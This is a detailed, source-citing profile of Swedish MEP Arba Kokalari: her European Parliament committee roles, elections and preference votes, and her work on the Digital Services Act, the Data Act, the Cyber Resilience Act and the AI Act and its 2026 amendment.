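# Arba Kokalari: career, committee posts and digital-policy work in the European Parliament

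## Her posts in the European Parliament and what they involve

Arba Kokalari is a Swedish politician from the Moderate Party (Moderaterna), the country's main centre-right party, and has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2019. Her most important work on AI law came in 2026, when she and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara led Parliament's negotiators on the AI omnibus, which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Earlier, she represented her political group in negotiations on the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content.

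She kept her seat in the European Parliament after Sweden's general election of September 2026. On 22 October she spoke in a plenary debate on AI governance in Strasbourg (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*), and on 26 October Stanciuc still called her an MEP (2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The September election was for the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, and would have affected her European seat only if she had left it for a Riksdag seat or a ministerial post, because EU law bars MEPs from holding either.

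Her committee seats are slightly less certain, because the list of positions on the EPP Group's *Arba Kokalari* page is undated and may be older than the election. But Parliament fills committee seats at the start of each five-year term and again halfway through, so there is little reason to expect a change before this term's midpoint in early 2027.

### Party, group and committee

Swedish voters choose among national parties, but MEPs sit in Parliament by political group, and a group needs at least 23 members from at least seven countries. The Moderates belong to the EPP Group, whose *Our Members* page describes it as centre-right and as the largest and oldest group in Parliament. A list from the European Parliament office in Stockholm shows five of Sweden's 21 MEPs in the group: four Moderates and one Christian Democrat, from parties that compete for votes in Sweden.

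MEPs win their seats through national parties, but their political groups matter more to their daily work. The groups divide committee seats, speaking time and reports among themselves, roughly in proportion to their size. Each group also agrees on a position before votes, but cannot force its members to follow it.

Even the largest group, the EPP, is well short of a majority, so an EPP member who leads a file has to find votes in other groups. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (Sieps), lists the November 2024 vote that put Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission in office as 370 in favour, 282 against and 36 abstentions.

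Most of the detailed work on a law happens in committee. Kokalari's main committee is the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which deals with product safety, customs, consumer contracts, technical standards and much of the law on online platforms. In April 2026, for instance, it invited a representative of the shopping platform Temu to discuss unsafe and illegal products, according to the European Parliament's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* page.

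Her other full seat is on the Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality (FEMM). FEMM handles fewer laws and writes more own-initiative reports, which state Parliament's view and call for action but are not binding. It also runs an annual gender equality week, as Parliament's research service, EPRS, notes. She is the only Swedish member of the EPP Group on either committee.

### Members, substitutes and rapporteurs

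Full members of a committee can speak, propose amendments, take charge of reports and vote. Substitutes can do the same, except that they vote only in place of an absent full member from the same political group. They usually spend less time on the committee's work.

A rapporteur is the MEP who drafts Parliament's position on a file and then leads its negotiators. The groups compete for these jobs with points. Each group gets points based on its size, and its coordinator, the MEP who speaks for the group in that committee, uses them on the files the group wants. The group that wins a file then picks the rapporteur. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) of IMCO's meeting on 27 and 28 March 2023 show that the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) used two points to get a proposal on the repair of goods, and the liberal Renew group used two for one on environmental claims in advertising. The EPP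 Group and the Greens each used only one point to get an own-initiative report, on virtual worlds and addictive design respectively.

Each of the other political groups may appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate on its behalf. A rapporteur who ignores the shadow rapporteurs risks losing the vote.

When a proposal falls squarely across two committees, each can name a rapporteur. The AI omnibus had two because IMCO shared the report with the civil liberties committee (LIBE). The European Parliament's *Arba Kokalari* page lists both her and McNamara on the report. Press accounts that say she "led" the work are right but leave out McNamara's role. Assita Kanko, a Belgian conservative, was one of the shadow rapporteurs, as the European Parliament's *Assita Kanko* page shows.

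### Her committees and delegations since 2019

The biography on the EPP Group's website still describes 2019–2024 as the current term, so it is a fair guide only to her first term. For her second, the list of positions below the biography and the Stockholm office's list give the same committees.

| Role | July 2019 to July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full committee member | IMCO; FEMM | IMCO; FEMM |
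| Substitute committee member | Foreign Affairs | Economic and Monetary Affairs; Employment and Social Affairs |
| Delegation member | United States | Albania |
| Delegation substitute | Belarus; Euronest (eastern neighbours); African, Caribbean and Pacific states | United States; Canada |

Delegations maintain contact with parliaments outside the EU and have no part in making laws. She has a personal connection to the Albanian one, since she was born in Tirana. In her first term she was also the EPP Group's vice-coordinator in FEMM, which made her deputy to the person who bids for reports and organises the group's votes. She has kept the same two full seats throughout, while her substitute seats have moved from foreign policy to economics and labour.

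Kokalari may also have another role. In June 2026, Periskopi's *Albanian Arba Kokalari takes key role in European Parliament* reported that Parliament had appointed her to its "Equality Commission" to help draft policy on AI and gender equality. She had sat on FEMM for seven years by then, so the article cannot mean that she had just joined it. It may refer to a new committee report, but the wording is too vague to tell.

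### From a draft to a law

Only the European Commission can formally propose most EU laws. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, must then agree on the same text. IMCO's March 2023 meeting is a good example of Parliament's role because its agenda included files at nearly every stage.

The committee's work on a proposal begins with a general discussion. For example, it held a first exchange of views on a proposal about data from short-term rentals, with Commission staff present to answer questions. The rapporteur then writes a draft report, which is in effect a list of changes to the Commission's text. The German EPP member Andreas Schwab had reached this stage with three linked proposals on emergencies in the single market. After the debate on 28 March, his colleagues had until 4 p.m. on 30 March to submit amendments.

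There can be hundreds of amendments, many of them overlapping. The rapporteur and the shadows try in private to merge them into compromise amendments that enough groups can support. At the meeting, Kokalari also spoke on another file at this stage, on ecodesign requirements for products. David Cormand of the Greens was drafting IMCO's opinion on that file. An opinion is a committee's advice on a proposal that another committee leads.

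The committee then votes, normally once to adopt the report and once to decide whether to open negotiations with the Council. Parliament's president announces in plenary any decision to negotiate, and a tenth of all MEPs can demand a plenary vote on it. If nobody demands a vote, or if the plenary approves the decision, the committee's text becomes the negotiating mandate.

The negotiations take place in trilogues, closed meetings among Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The rapporteur leads for Parliament with the shadow rapporteurs present, and diplomats or ministers from the country holding the Council's rotating presidency represent the governments. The Commission defends its proposal and often suggests compromise wording.

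On 15 April 2026, after the first trilogue on the AI omnibus, Kokalari reported back to committee members who had not been in the room, according to the European Parliament's *Commission du marché intérieur et de la protection des consommateurs*, the French version of IMCO's news page.

The text of a law still has to be finished after negotiators reach a political deal. They reached one on a consumer credit law on 1 December 2022, for example, and almost four months later IMCO's chair told the coordinators that the shadow rapporteurs had endorsed the finished text. The committee and the full Parliament then vote on the agreed version, and the Council adopts it. A regulation applies directly across the EU, while a directive sets goals that each country must write its own rules to meet.

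### The directive on financial services sold at a distance

At the March 2023 meeting, Kokalari had her own file, a May 2022 Commission proposal to replace a 2002 directive on financial services sold to consumers by phone or online. The directive predated smartphones and most online banking. The Commission wanted to repeal it and put updated rules into the EU's general directive on consumer rights, where they would apply to products not covered by a more specific law.

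The proposal kept the customer's right to withdraw from a contract, usually within 14 days, and added a button for doing so online. It also required clearer information before a sale and gave customers dealing with a chatbot or automated adviser the right to ask for a human.

As rapporteur for IMCO, Kokalari drafted the committee's changes. The committee adopted her report on 28 March 2023 by 25 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. All 12 EPP members who voted supported it, as did all seven from Renew, three conservatives, two members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, and the committee's Green chair, Anna Cavazzini. All nine Socialists and both members of The Left abstained.

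That was an unusually cool reception. The committee adopted four other texts that morning, and none of them drew more than three abstentions.

The committee then voted by 41 to one to enter negotiations. Eight of the nine Socialists now voted in favour, as did both members of The Left. The German Socialist René Repasi cast the only vote against. Most likely, the left had reservations about Kokalari's text but preferred to pursue them in the talks rather than hold up the file. The vote gave her a negotiating mandate backed by nearly the whole committee, although only a little over half had endorsed the text itself.

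As rapporteur, she led Parliament's side in the trilogues, which produced an agreement in June 2023. Parliament approved it in October, and it became Directive (EU) 2023/2673 in November. The biggest change from the Commission's proposal was to extend the withdrawal button requirement from financial services to all distance contracts that consumers conclude online and have a right to cancel, such as buying shoes from a shop's website. Parliament and the Council agreed on this change together, so crediting it to her personally would overstate her role. National rules under the directive have applied since 19 June 2026.

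### The Istanbul Convention

Her other large file outside digital policy concerned the Istanbul Convention. It followed a different procedure, and she had much less control over the text. The convention, a 2011 treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. States that join must criminalise acts such as stalking, rape and forced marriage, fund shelters and helplines, and accept visits from outside monitors.

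The Commission proposed in 2016 that the EU join the treaty alongside its member states, and the EU signed it in 2017. The last step, formal accession, then stalled in the Council because several governments objected to the treaty, particularly its use of the word "gender".

Parliament can give or refuse its consent to a treaty of this kind, but it cannot amend the text. A rapporteur recommends whether to consent and can also draft an interim report pressing the Council to act. Kokalari was joint rapporteur for FEMM, and Łukasz Kohut, a Polish member of the Socialist group, was joint rapporteur for LIBE. In their interim report, which Parliament adopted in February 2023, they urged the Council to complete the accession without further delay.

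By then the legal obstacle was gone. Parliament had asked the EU's Court of Justice for an opinion in 2019, before Kokalari arrived. In October 2021 the court answered that the Council could decide by qualified majority and did not have to wait for every member state to agree. The Council asked for Parliament's consent in February 2023.

Parliament gave its consent on 10 May 2023 in two votes, because the Council had split the accession into two decisions. The part on the EU's own institutions and administration passed by 472 votes to 62, with 73 abstentions. The part on judicial cooperation and asylum passed by 464 to 81, with 45 abstentions.

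She pushed for ratification, and the Obama Foundation's *Arba Kokalari*, a profile from a leadership programme she took part in, credits her with having done so "successfully". But she shared the post with Kohut, and the court's opinion and the Council's change of course probably did more to bring ratification about than any rapporteur could. Her more distinctive contribution may have been within her own group, where some national delegations came from parties hostile to the treaty, though the totals alone cannot confirm that.

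The Council completed the EU's accession in June 2023. The convention has bound the EU since 1 October of that year, but only in areas within the EU's powers. Six member states had not ratified the convention when Parliament voted, and the EU's accession did not require them to.

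## Education, Stockholm politics and two European elections

Kokalari was 32 when she took her seat in the European Parliament in July 2019. She had run once before, unsuccessfully, and had worked in youth politics, city government, the Foreign Ministry and corporate communications.

She was born in Tirana on 27 November 1986, while Albania was still a communist dictatorship, and grew up in Stockholm. Her great-aunt was Musine Kokalari, a writer who helped found a social democratic party in Albania during the Second World War and later went to prison under the communist government.

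Kokalari studied at Stockholm University, but her subject, her years there and whether she took a degree are unclear. The EPP Group's biography omits her education.

### Youth politics and the Foreign Ministry

Kokalari's first known party post was international secretary of the Moderate Youth League, the party's organisation for people aged 12 to 30. The league says it has more than 20,000 members and belongs to several international federations of centre-right youth groups. Her role made her responsible for contacts with such groups.

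The best account of these years is a short, undated biography from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. It mentions her 2014 candidacies in the past tense and her youth-league post in the present. She turned 30 in November 2016, so the text probably dates from late 2014 to 2016.

According to the same biography, she had by then worked as a political adviser in the minister's office at the Foreign Ministry. Such advisers are political appointees who leave with their minister. Carl Bildt, a Moderate, was foreign minister from 2006 until the party's government lost power in autumn 2014, so she almost certainly worked there during that period.

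In 2014 Kokalari stood for the European Parliament in May and the Riksdag in September, but won neither seat. The Moderates took only 13.7% of the vote in the European election and three of Sweden's 20 seats, which made it hard for a newcomer on their list to win one.

She then moved up to the Youth of the European People's Party (YEPP), which links the youth wings of the EPP's member parties. YEPP's *New board elected in Porto* reports that more than 250 congress delegates elected her as one of nine vice-presidents, in addition to a first vice-president. The announcement gives the date as 16 May without a year. The year was almost certainly 2015, because another vice-president represented the youth wing of France's UMP, which changed its name two weeks later.

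Through the post, she met people rising in the parties she would later work with, though it gave her no power over EU law. The president, Konstantinos Kyranakis of Greece, and the vice-presidents from Norway and France all later sat in their national parliaments.

### Which city body she sat on

The Policy Center's biography calls her a member of the "Stockholm City Local Government", which is not the name of any one body. The city has an elected council, the *kommunfullmäktige*, and many committees that run its services. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean the council.

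Only her committee posts can be confirmed. She led the Moderate group on the culture committee, whose responsibilities include libraries, museums and arts grants. She also sat on the district committee for Södermalm, the island south of the old town. District committees handle local services such as preschools and care for the elderly.

The city council elects these committees from names that the parties put forward, and it can choose people who are not councillors. According to Stockholms stad's *Ny mandatperiod* (2022), a paper for the council's appointments after the 2022 election, the council was to choose 13 members and 13 substitutes for a district committee such as Bromma's. Kokalari's committee seats therefore do not show that she was a city councillor. She may have been one, but it is safer to describe her as a committee politician who led her party's group on culture.

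Kokalari probably held that role during the 2014 to 2018 council term, when a left-wing and green coalition governed Stockholm and the Moderates were the main opposition party. An opposition group leader speaks for the party in the committee and drafts its counter-proposals, but cannot expect to win many votes.

### Corporate jobs and board seats

New MEPs must declare the jobs and board memberships they held in the three years before they took office. Kokalari's June 2019 declaration, which the transparency site Parltrack reproduces, therefore goes back to roughly mid-2016.

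It lists two employers. She worked in media relations at Electrolux, the Swedish maker of household appliances, and in public relations at Tre, a mobile phone operator. The EPP Group gives her Electrolux title as global media relations manager. Electrolux sells to consumers across borders and Tre operates under EU telecoms rules, so she came to the internal market committee with some knowledge of businesses that its laws affect. But both jobs were in communications, and nothing in the titles suggests that she worked on product design, regulation or technology.

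The declaration also lists the Södermalm committee, the board of the Stockholm Moderates and the board of the city theatre, which Stockholm owns. The seat on the party board may have mattered most, because it put her in the leadership of one of the Moderates' most important regional branches while the party was choosing its candidates for the 2019 European election.

### How Swedish voters choose their MEPs

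Sweden is a single constituency in European elections. Voters choose one party's ballot paper, which lists candidates in the party's preferred order, and may cast a preference vote by marking one name. In 2024, about 46% of all voters did so, but only 38% of those who chose the Moderates.

The count first settles how many seats each party gets. A party needs at least 4% of the valid votes to qualify (Oelbermann and Pukelsheim, 2020, *The European Elections of May 2019*). Officials then award the seats one at a time. For each seat, they divide every qualifying party's vote by a number that depends on how many seats it has already won: 1.2 for none, 3 for one, 5 for two, 7 for three and so on. The party with the highest result gets the seat.

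Once each party's seats have been allocated, preference votes can affect which candidates take them. A candidate whose preference votes equal at least 5% of the party's total vote moves ahead of everyone who fell short. If several candidates reach 5%, they are ranked by their number of preference votes. The party's remaining seats go to the other candidates in list order, regardless of their preference votes.

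A candidate who narrowly misses the threshold therefore gains nothing in the ranking from preference votes. Valmyndigheten's *Fördelning av mandat i Europaparlamentet* (2024), the Election Authority's formal decision on the 2024 result, shows that Maria Rosander, fifth on the Sweden Democrats' list, won 27,159 preference votes, far more than the candidates in second and third place. She was 487 short of the 27,646 she needed, so her preference votes did not affect the ranking, and the party's three seats went to the first three names on its list.

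In all eight parties, the seats that year went to the candidates at the top of the list, so preference votes did not change who won any of Sweden's 21 seats.

### List order elected her both times

Kokalari fell far short of the preference-vote threshold in both elections. The table compares her preference votes, and those of the Moderates' lead candidate Tomas Tobé, with the number required.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
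|---|---|---|
| Votes for the Moderates | about 699,000 | 736,079 |
| Preference votes needed (5%) | about 34,900 | 36,804 |
| Kokalari's preference votes | 10,284 | 6,750 |
| Her share of the party's vote | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Tobé's preference votes | 150,726 | 173,223 |
| Seats for the Moderates | 4 | 4 |

In 2019 Kokalari received less than a third of the personal votes she needed to move up her party's list, and in 2024 less than a fifth. Both times she won her seat through her position on the list.

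Kokalari won her seat in 2024 because of her place on the Moderates' list. She was fourth, and the party won four seats. Boriana Åberg, in fifth place, had 11,049 preference votes, and Gustaf Göthberg, in sixth, had 7,845. Both received more preference votes than Kokalari, but neither won a seat. If preference votes alone had decided the result, Åberg would have taken the fourth seat and Kokalari would have finished sixth. Åberg became the first substitute, next in line if any of the four left.

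Valmyndigheten's decision also shows the figure 243,438 beside Kokalari's name, which is a ranking number, not a vote total. Officials divided the 730,314 ballots cast with the Moderates' printed list by one for Jessica Polfjärd, by two for Jörgen Warborn and by three for Kokalari. When a party has only one list, this calculation reproduces the list order.

Missing the preference-vote threshold in 2024 was not unusual and does not make Kokalari's seat less legitimate. Polfjärd and Warborn also missed it by a wide margin, with 16,160 and 12,072 preference votes, and Tobé was the only Moderate to pass it. A voter can mark only one name, and Tobé received 62% of all the preference votes cast for the party, leaving about 107,000 for the other 32 candidates.

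Kokalari's preference votes fell by about a third between the two elections, although the party's vote rose by 5% and she had spent five years in Parliament, where she worked on some prominent laws. She evidently had much stronger support within the party than among voters, since the party ranked her on its list above candidates who later won more preference votes.

### Did she "secure" the fourth seat?

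Moderaterna's *Halvtid i mandatperioden* (2022), a brochure about the first half of the 2019–2024 term, says that Kokalari entered Parliament in 2019 and "secured" a fourth seat for the Moderates. The party did gain a seat that year, but crediting her with it is doubtful. The party's share of the vote rose to 16.8%, and Berg's *Europaparlamentsvalet 2019* (2019), an analysis of the election for Sieps, counts it among four parties that each gained one seat.

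Applying the method above to the 2019 vote shares in Valmyndigheten's *Election results* (2026) shows that the Moderates narrowly won their fourth seat, the last of the 20 Sweden filled that May. Their vote divided by seven came to about 99,800. The Greens were next, with about 95,700 for what would have been their third seat, and the Left Party followed with about 94,100 for a second. When Britain left the EU in 2020, Sweden received a 21st seat, and the Greens took it.

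The margin was small enough that a popular candidate could in principle have decided who won the seat. The Moderates would have kept it even if about 29,000 of their voters had abstained. Direct switching would have hurt them more because it also helps a rival, and they would have lost the seat if about 12,000 of their voters had moved to either the Greens or the Left.

Kokalari received 10,284 preference votes. The Moderates would still have won their fourth seat if all those voters had stayed at home, and would narrowly have kept it if they had all voted for the Greens or the Left instead. Many of them would surely have voted for the Moderates without her on the list, so both scenarios overstate the votes the party would have lost without her.

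The party probably used "secured" loosely, to mean that she filled its fourth seat. Her campaign may have won over people who then marked Tobé's name or nobody's, which her preference votes would not show. But to tip the result, she would have had to bring in more voters than the number who marked her own name, and there is no evidence that she did. In the foreword to the same brochure, all four of the party's MEPs present the gain as the party's joint achievement.

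The seat was safer in 2024. It was again the 20th to be filled, but this time out of 21, and the Moderates would have lost it to the Social Democrats only if about 74,000 of their voters had stayed home.

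## Negotiating the Digital Services Act for the EPP Group

The most important law of Kokalari's first term was the Digital Services Act (DSA). She was the EPP Group's shadow rapporteur for it in IMCO. The rapporteur was Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat.

### What the law requires

The DSA sets out what online services must do about illegal material and how they must treat the people who post it. Other EU laws and national laws, not the DSA, define which posts or products are illegal.

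Any service that stores users' content must give people an easy way to report material they think is illegal. The service decides whether to remove the material, and if it does, it must tell the person who posted it why. But a service can lose its protection from liability if it knows it is hosting illegal content and fails to act quickly.

Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also let users appeal against decisions, give priority to reports from approved expert bodies called trusted flaggers, and suspend people who often post clearly illegal content. Marketplaces must check who their traders are as well.

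The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, they must assess how their services could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections or children, for example through how their algorithms recommend posts. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

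### From proposal to law

| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | Commission's proposal | | | |
| 14 December 2021 | IMCO's vote on the report | 36 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 January 2022 | Parliament's negotiating position | 530 | 78 | 80 |
| 23 April 2022 | Trilogue deal | | | |
| 5 July 2022 | Parliament's final vote | 539 | 54 | 30 |

The Council approved the Digital Services Act in October 2022. The law has applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023 and to everyone else since 17 February 2024.

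Kokalari had considerable leverage in these talks because she spoke for the largest group. Without the EPP, Schaldemose would have needed almost every vote from the liberals and the groups to their left to win in plenary. In the end they backed the same text. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose’s draft report on DSA proposal* reports that after the committee vote, Schaldemose spoke of "democratically reclaiming our online environment", while Kokalari said the law would end a digital "Wild West" run by big companies. Kokalari used the same phrase in *Negotiation breakthrough* (2022), a statement the EPP Group released at 2:22 a.m. on the night of the trilogue deal.

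### What she wanted from the law

Kokalari was wary of new rules even before the Commission made its proposal. In 2020, IMCO was drafting a report that requested a new digital law, and the draft attributed problems exposed by the pandemic to "serious shortcomings" in the existing rules. One of her amendments, listed in Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2020/2018(INL)*, instead attributed them to poor compliance with existing consumer law, in areas such as passenger rights. Poor compliance would call for better enforcement, but not necessarily a new law.

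Her other main concern was to stop national governments from adding their own rules. The clearest example is her amendment to the DSA's sister law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the market power of the biggest platforms, or "gatekeepers". The Commission's text already barred countries from imposing extra obligations on gatekeepers for the purpose of keeping markets fair and open. Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2020/0374(COD)* includes one that extended the bar to gatekeepers' services that the DMA did not regulate.

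After the January 2022 vote, Kokalari summed up her position on the DSA in *Digital Services Act time to end the digital wild west*, an article for *The Parliament Magazine*. She argued that too much regulation could harm free speech and burden companies with bureaucracy. She wanted one general law for all online services, with separate laws for matters such as advertising, media content and copyright.

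She got only part of what she wanted on advertising. Schaldemose had proposed that services target advertising only at users who agreed to it. The final law does not go that far, but it bans platforms from using profiling to target ads at children, and from using sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation to target ads at anyone.

### The dispute over upload filters

Moderaterna says in its 2022 mid-term brochure that Schaldemose and "the left groups" proposed mandatory upload filters during the negotiations, and that Kokalari rallied opposition in Parliament and got the requirement removed.

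An upload filter is software that checks a post, picture or video before it appears online. Some filters look for copies of files already identified as illegal. Others estimate from the content itself whether it is likely to break the law. The party objected that filters would very probably catch lawful material too.

This is a serious objection, because a filter that detects a terrorist video may also block a news report that contains a clip from it. When nearly all posts are lawful, even a low error rate can block many of them. Suppose users upload a million posts a day and 1,000 are illegal. A filter that catches 99% of the illegal posts and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones would stop 990 illegal posts and 9,990 lawful ones.

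But Schaldemose's first draft did not propose a general filter. Article 7 of the Commission's proposal banned any general duty to monitor users' content. *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Schaldemose, 2021), put forward in May, left that ban unchanged, since its amendments skip from Article 6 to Article 8.

Kokalari came closest to requiring a filter in her proposed rules for online marketplaces. Marketplaces would have had to keep illegal content from reappearing once they had identified and removed it, and to take preventive measures, such as random checks, to keep illegal offers off their sites. A large marketplace could hardly block repeat listings without software that compares new listings with removed ones, so in practice the rules would have required a kind of filter. But it would have applied to shops' listings and not to social media posts,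 which are the main worry for free speech.

Schaldemose also wanted fixed deadlines for services to remove illegal content they knew about. They would have 24 hours if the content could seriously harm, for instance, public security, public health or consumers' safety, and seven days otherwise. She took the idea from a German law and argued that platforms needed time to judge whether content was legal, but that some posts could do great damage. Short deadlines can push platforms to delete whatever they are unsure about or to rely more on software, but they do not require platforms to filter uploads.

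Kokalari also narrowed the definition of illegal content to avoid "excessive takedown", explaining that a video of a speeding car should not count as illegal just because speeding is. Platforms would have needed safeguards such as human oversight when voluntarily searching for illegal content, and a judicial authority's approval before suspending a politician's account.

The party may mean a later proposal, since most of the bargaining between May and December 2021 was private. If it means the published draft, its account is exaggerated.

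Kokalari was far from the only opponent of upload filters. *Fix What is Broken vs Break What Works*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, describes a campaign against "error-prone upload filters" and criticises leading politicians in Parliament for encouraging them. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP in the Greens' group, opposed them too. He was the civil liberties committee's rapporteur on the DSA and took part in both the IMCO talks and the trilogues. He calls the final result disappointing in *Digital Services Act DSA (Archive)*. His role makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between the left and everyone else.

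The party wrote most of its brochure before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so its claims are about Parliament's January position, not the final law. That position was tougher on mandatory filters because it included a sentence saying that nobody could oblige services to use automated tools to moderate content. The final article on monitoring omits that sentence but keeps the Commission's original ban on general monitoring. Platforms can still choose to use filters.

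### Small firms and reporting

The party also claims that she "pushed through" DSA proposals to reduce the burden on small and medium-sized firms and, more modestly, that she pushed to keep overly bureaucratic reporting requirements for tech companies out of the law.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Schaldemose's draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties for online platforms | Micro and small firms exempt | No exemption | Micro and small firms exempt |
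| Annual reports on content moderation | Micro and small firms exempt | Only micro firms exempt | Micro and small firms exempt |
| Which platforms count as very large | At least 45 million users | At least 45 million users, or EU turnover above €50 million | At least 45 million users |
| Time limit for removing known illegal content | None fixed | 24 hours or seven days | None fixed |

The claim about small firms is true compared with Schaldemose's draft but not with the Commission's proposal. Schaldemose wanted to remove an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, but the final law kept it. Kokalari and others who wanted to keep the exemption therefore prevented a new burden but did little to lighten the one the Commission had proposed. One small improvement is that a firm that outgrows the exemption now normally has a year before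 most of the extra duties apply.

The word "medium-sized" is harder to defend. The exemption in the final law does not cover medium-sized firms, which have up to 249 employees.

Schaldemose wanted to include small firms, pointing out that consumer law does not distinguish between large and small companies and that illegal content can harm people whatever the size of the platform. She also cited the Commission's estimate that the cost of annual reports would be marginal. She still exempted micro firms, partly because the rule could otherwise have covered restaurants with open wifi.

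Her turnover test for very large platforms, which was dropped, would have had a bigger effect. A specialist marketplace with a few million users and more than €50 million in EU turnover could have faced the same risk assessments and audits as Facebook.

Even so, the final law requires a lot of reporting. Most platforms must publish yearly figures on moderation and send the Commission their reasons for each removal, which go into a public database. The very large ones must report on moderation twice a year. The party's claim that Kokalari argued for less reporting is well supported, but it is unclear how much reporting she personally kept out of the law.

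### The Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Parltrack's January 2025 snapshot lists 153 amendments by Kokalari on the DSA, 77 on the Data Act and 65 on the Cyber Resilience Act. The last two laws regulate connected products.

The Data Act gives people and companies a right to the data their connected products generate and lets them share it with others, such as an independent repair shop. It also makes it easier to switch between cloud providers. Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 500 votes to 23, with 110 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Data Act*.

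Kokalari tried to protect manufacturers' trade secrets. One of her amendments, listed in Parltrack's *77 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2022/0047(COD)*, would have required a cloud company holding such data to agree terms with the manufacturer before sharing it. On cloud services she sided more with customers, and wanted the planned phase-out of switching charges to include "egress fees", which providers charge customers for moving their data out. The final law covers these fees, but that alone does not show that her amendment was the reason.

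The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws before and after the sale. The European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) records the vote of 12 March 2024 as 517 to 12, with 78 abstentions.

Her amendments to this law, in Parltrack's *65 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2022/0272(COD)*, mostly favoured manufacturers, with mixed results:

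- **More time to comply.** The Commission proposed 24 months for most of the law and 12 for the reporting duties. Kokalari asked for 48 and 24. The final law gives 36 and 21.
- **Later reports of security flaws.** She wanted manufacturers to report a flaw that attackers were exploiting only after they had clear advice on how to fix it. This would have reduced the risk of a leak helping more attackers, but the authorities would have known less while users were most exposed. The final law requires a first warning within 24 hours, whether or not there is a fix.
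- **Voluntary certification.** She wanted security certificates for the most critical products to be optional. The final law lets the Commission make them compulsory.

The number of amendments measures an MEP's activity on a file, not her influence. Several MEPs can sign the same amendment, and Parltrack then counts it for each of them. For example, Amendment 201 to the DSA, on the meaning of "accessibility", appears both in Parltrack's *361 Amendments of Sandro GOZI related to 2020/0361(COD)* and in its list for Morten Løkkegaard, another liberal MEP.

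An MEP can also sign two versions of the same idea. Kokalari's 77 amendments to the Data Act include two almost identical definitions of a "data holder" and two similar passages on small firms. Amendment counts do not measure influence. Gozi has many more than the rapporteur, who has 210 in Parltrack's *210 Amendments of Christel SCHALDEMOSE related to 2020/0361(COD)*. A shadow rapporteur usually does her most important work on the compromise texts, which these lists do not credit to her.

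### Calls to enforce the DSA

Since her re-election, Kokalari has pressed for tougher enforcement of the DSA. In September 2024 she told Parliament that Swedish gangs were openly recruiting minors to commit murder through TikTok, Snapchat and Telegram. She called herself one of those responsible for the law and promised to push the new Commission to make the companies obey it.

That December she accused TikTok of enabling Russian interference in Romania's presidential election, which the country's constitutional court had just annulled. She said the EU would act against TikTok if the company did not act against Russian disinformation. The same day, the Commission opened a formal investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks.

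In a debate on the EU's digital rules on 8 October 2025, she said, "Now we need to enforce these laws that we already have in place". But she spent more of the speech on helping European companies grow, and called for simpler rules, more data sharing and faster adoption of AI. Two months later, the Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X.

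## Work on artificial intelligence, from the AI Act to its 2026 amendment

Kokalari had a minor part in writing the AI Act but led negotiations on its 2026 amendment. In 2022 she argued that AI systems already covered by a sector-specific law should not have to meet the act's high-risk requirements. The same issue nearly caused the 2026 negotiations to fail.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

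The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal but must meet demanding requirements. They include stand-alone systems for uses listed in the law, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

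Lighter rules apply to chatbots and to generators of text or images, mainly so that people know when they are dealing with AI. Almost no new duties apply to spam filters and most other everyday software. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules.

The provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, has most of the duties. The provider must reduce foreseeable risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight.

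### Her amendments to the original law

IMCO and LIBE handled the AI Act together. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Kokalari took part as a member of IMCO, and Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the changes she tabled or co-signed. As with the DSA, the number of amendments shows how active she was but not how much influence she had.

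The Commission's list of high-risk uses included software that advertises vacancies, filters applications or evaluates candidates. One of Kokalari's amendments, Amendment 3107, would have limited this to systems that make the final hiring decision. But employers often use software to narrow a large number of applications to a shortlist, from which a person then chooses. Under Kokalari's wording, a provider could have argued that such a tool was not high-risk, even though the applicants it screened out would never reach the final decision. The final law kept the broad wording, with an exception for some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

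The Commission wanted to ban the police from using live facial recognition and similar technology in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing children or preventing a terrorist attack. In two linked amendments, Kokalari proposed deleting the ban and putting the technology on the high-risk list, which would have made it legal, subject to the duties for high-risk systems. Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without those exceptions, but the final law is closer to the Commission's proposal.

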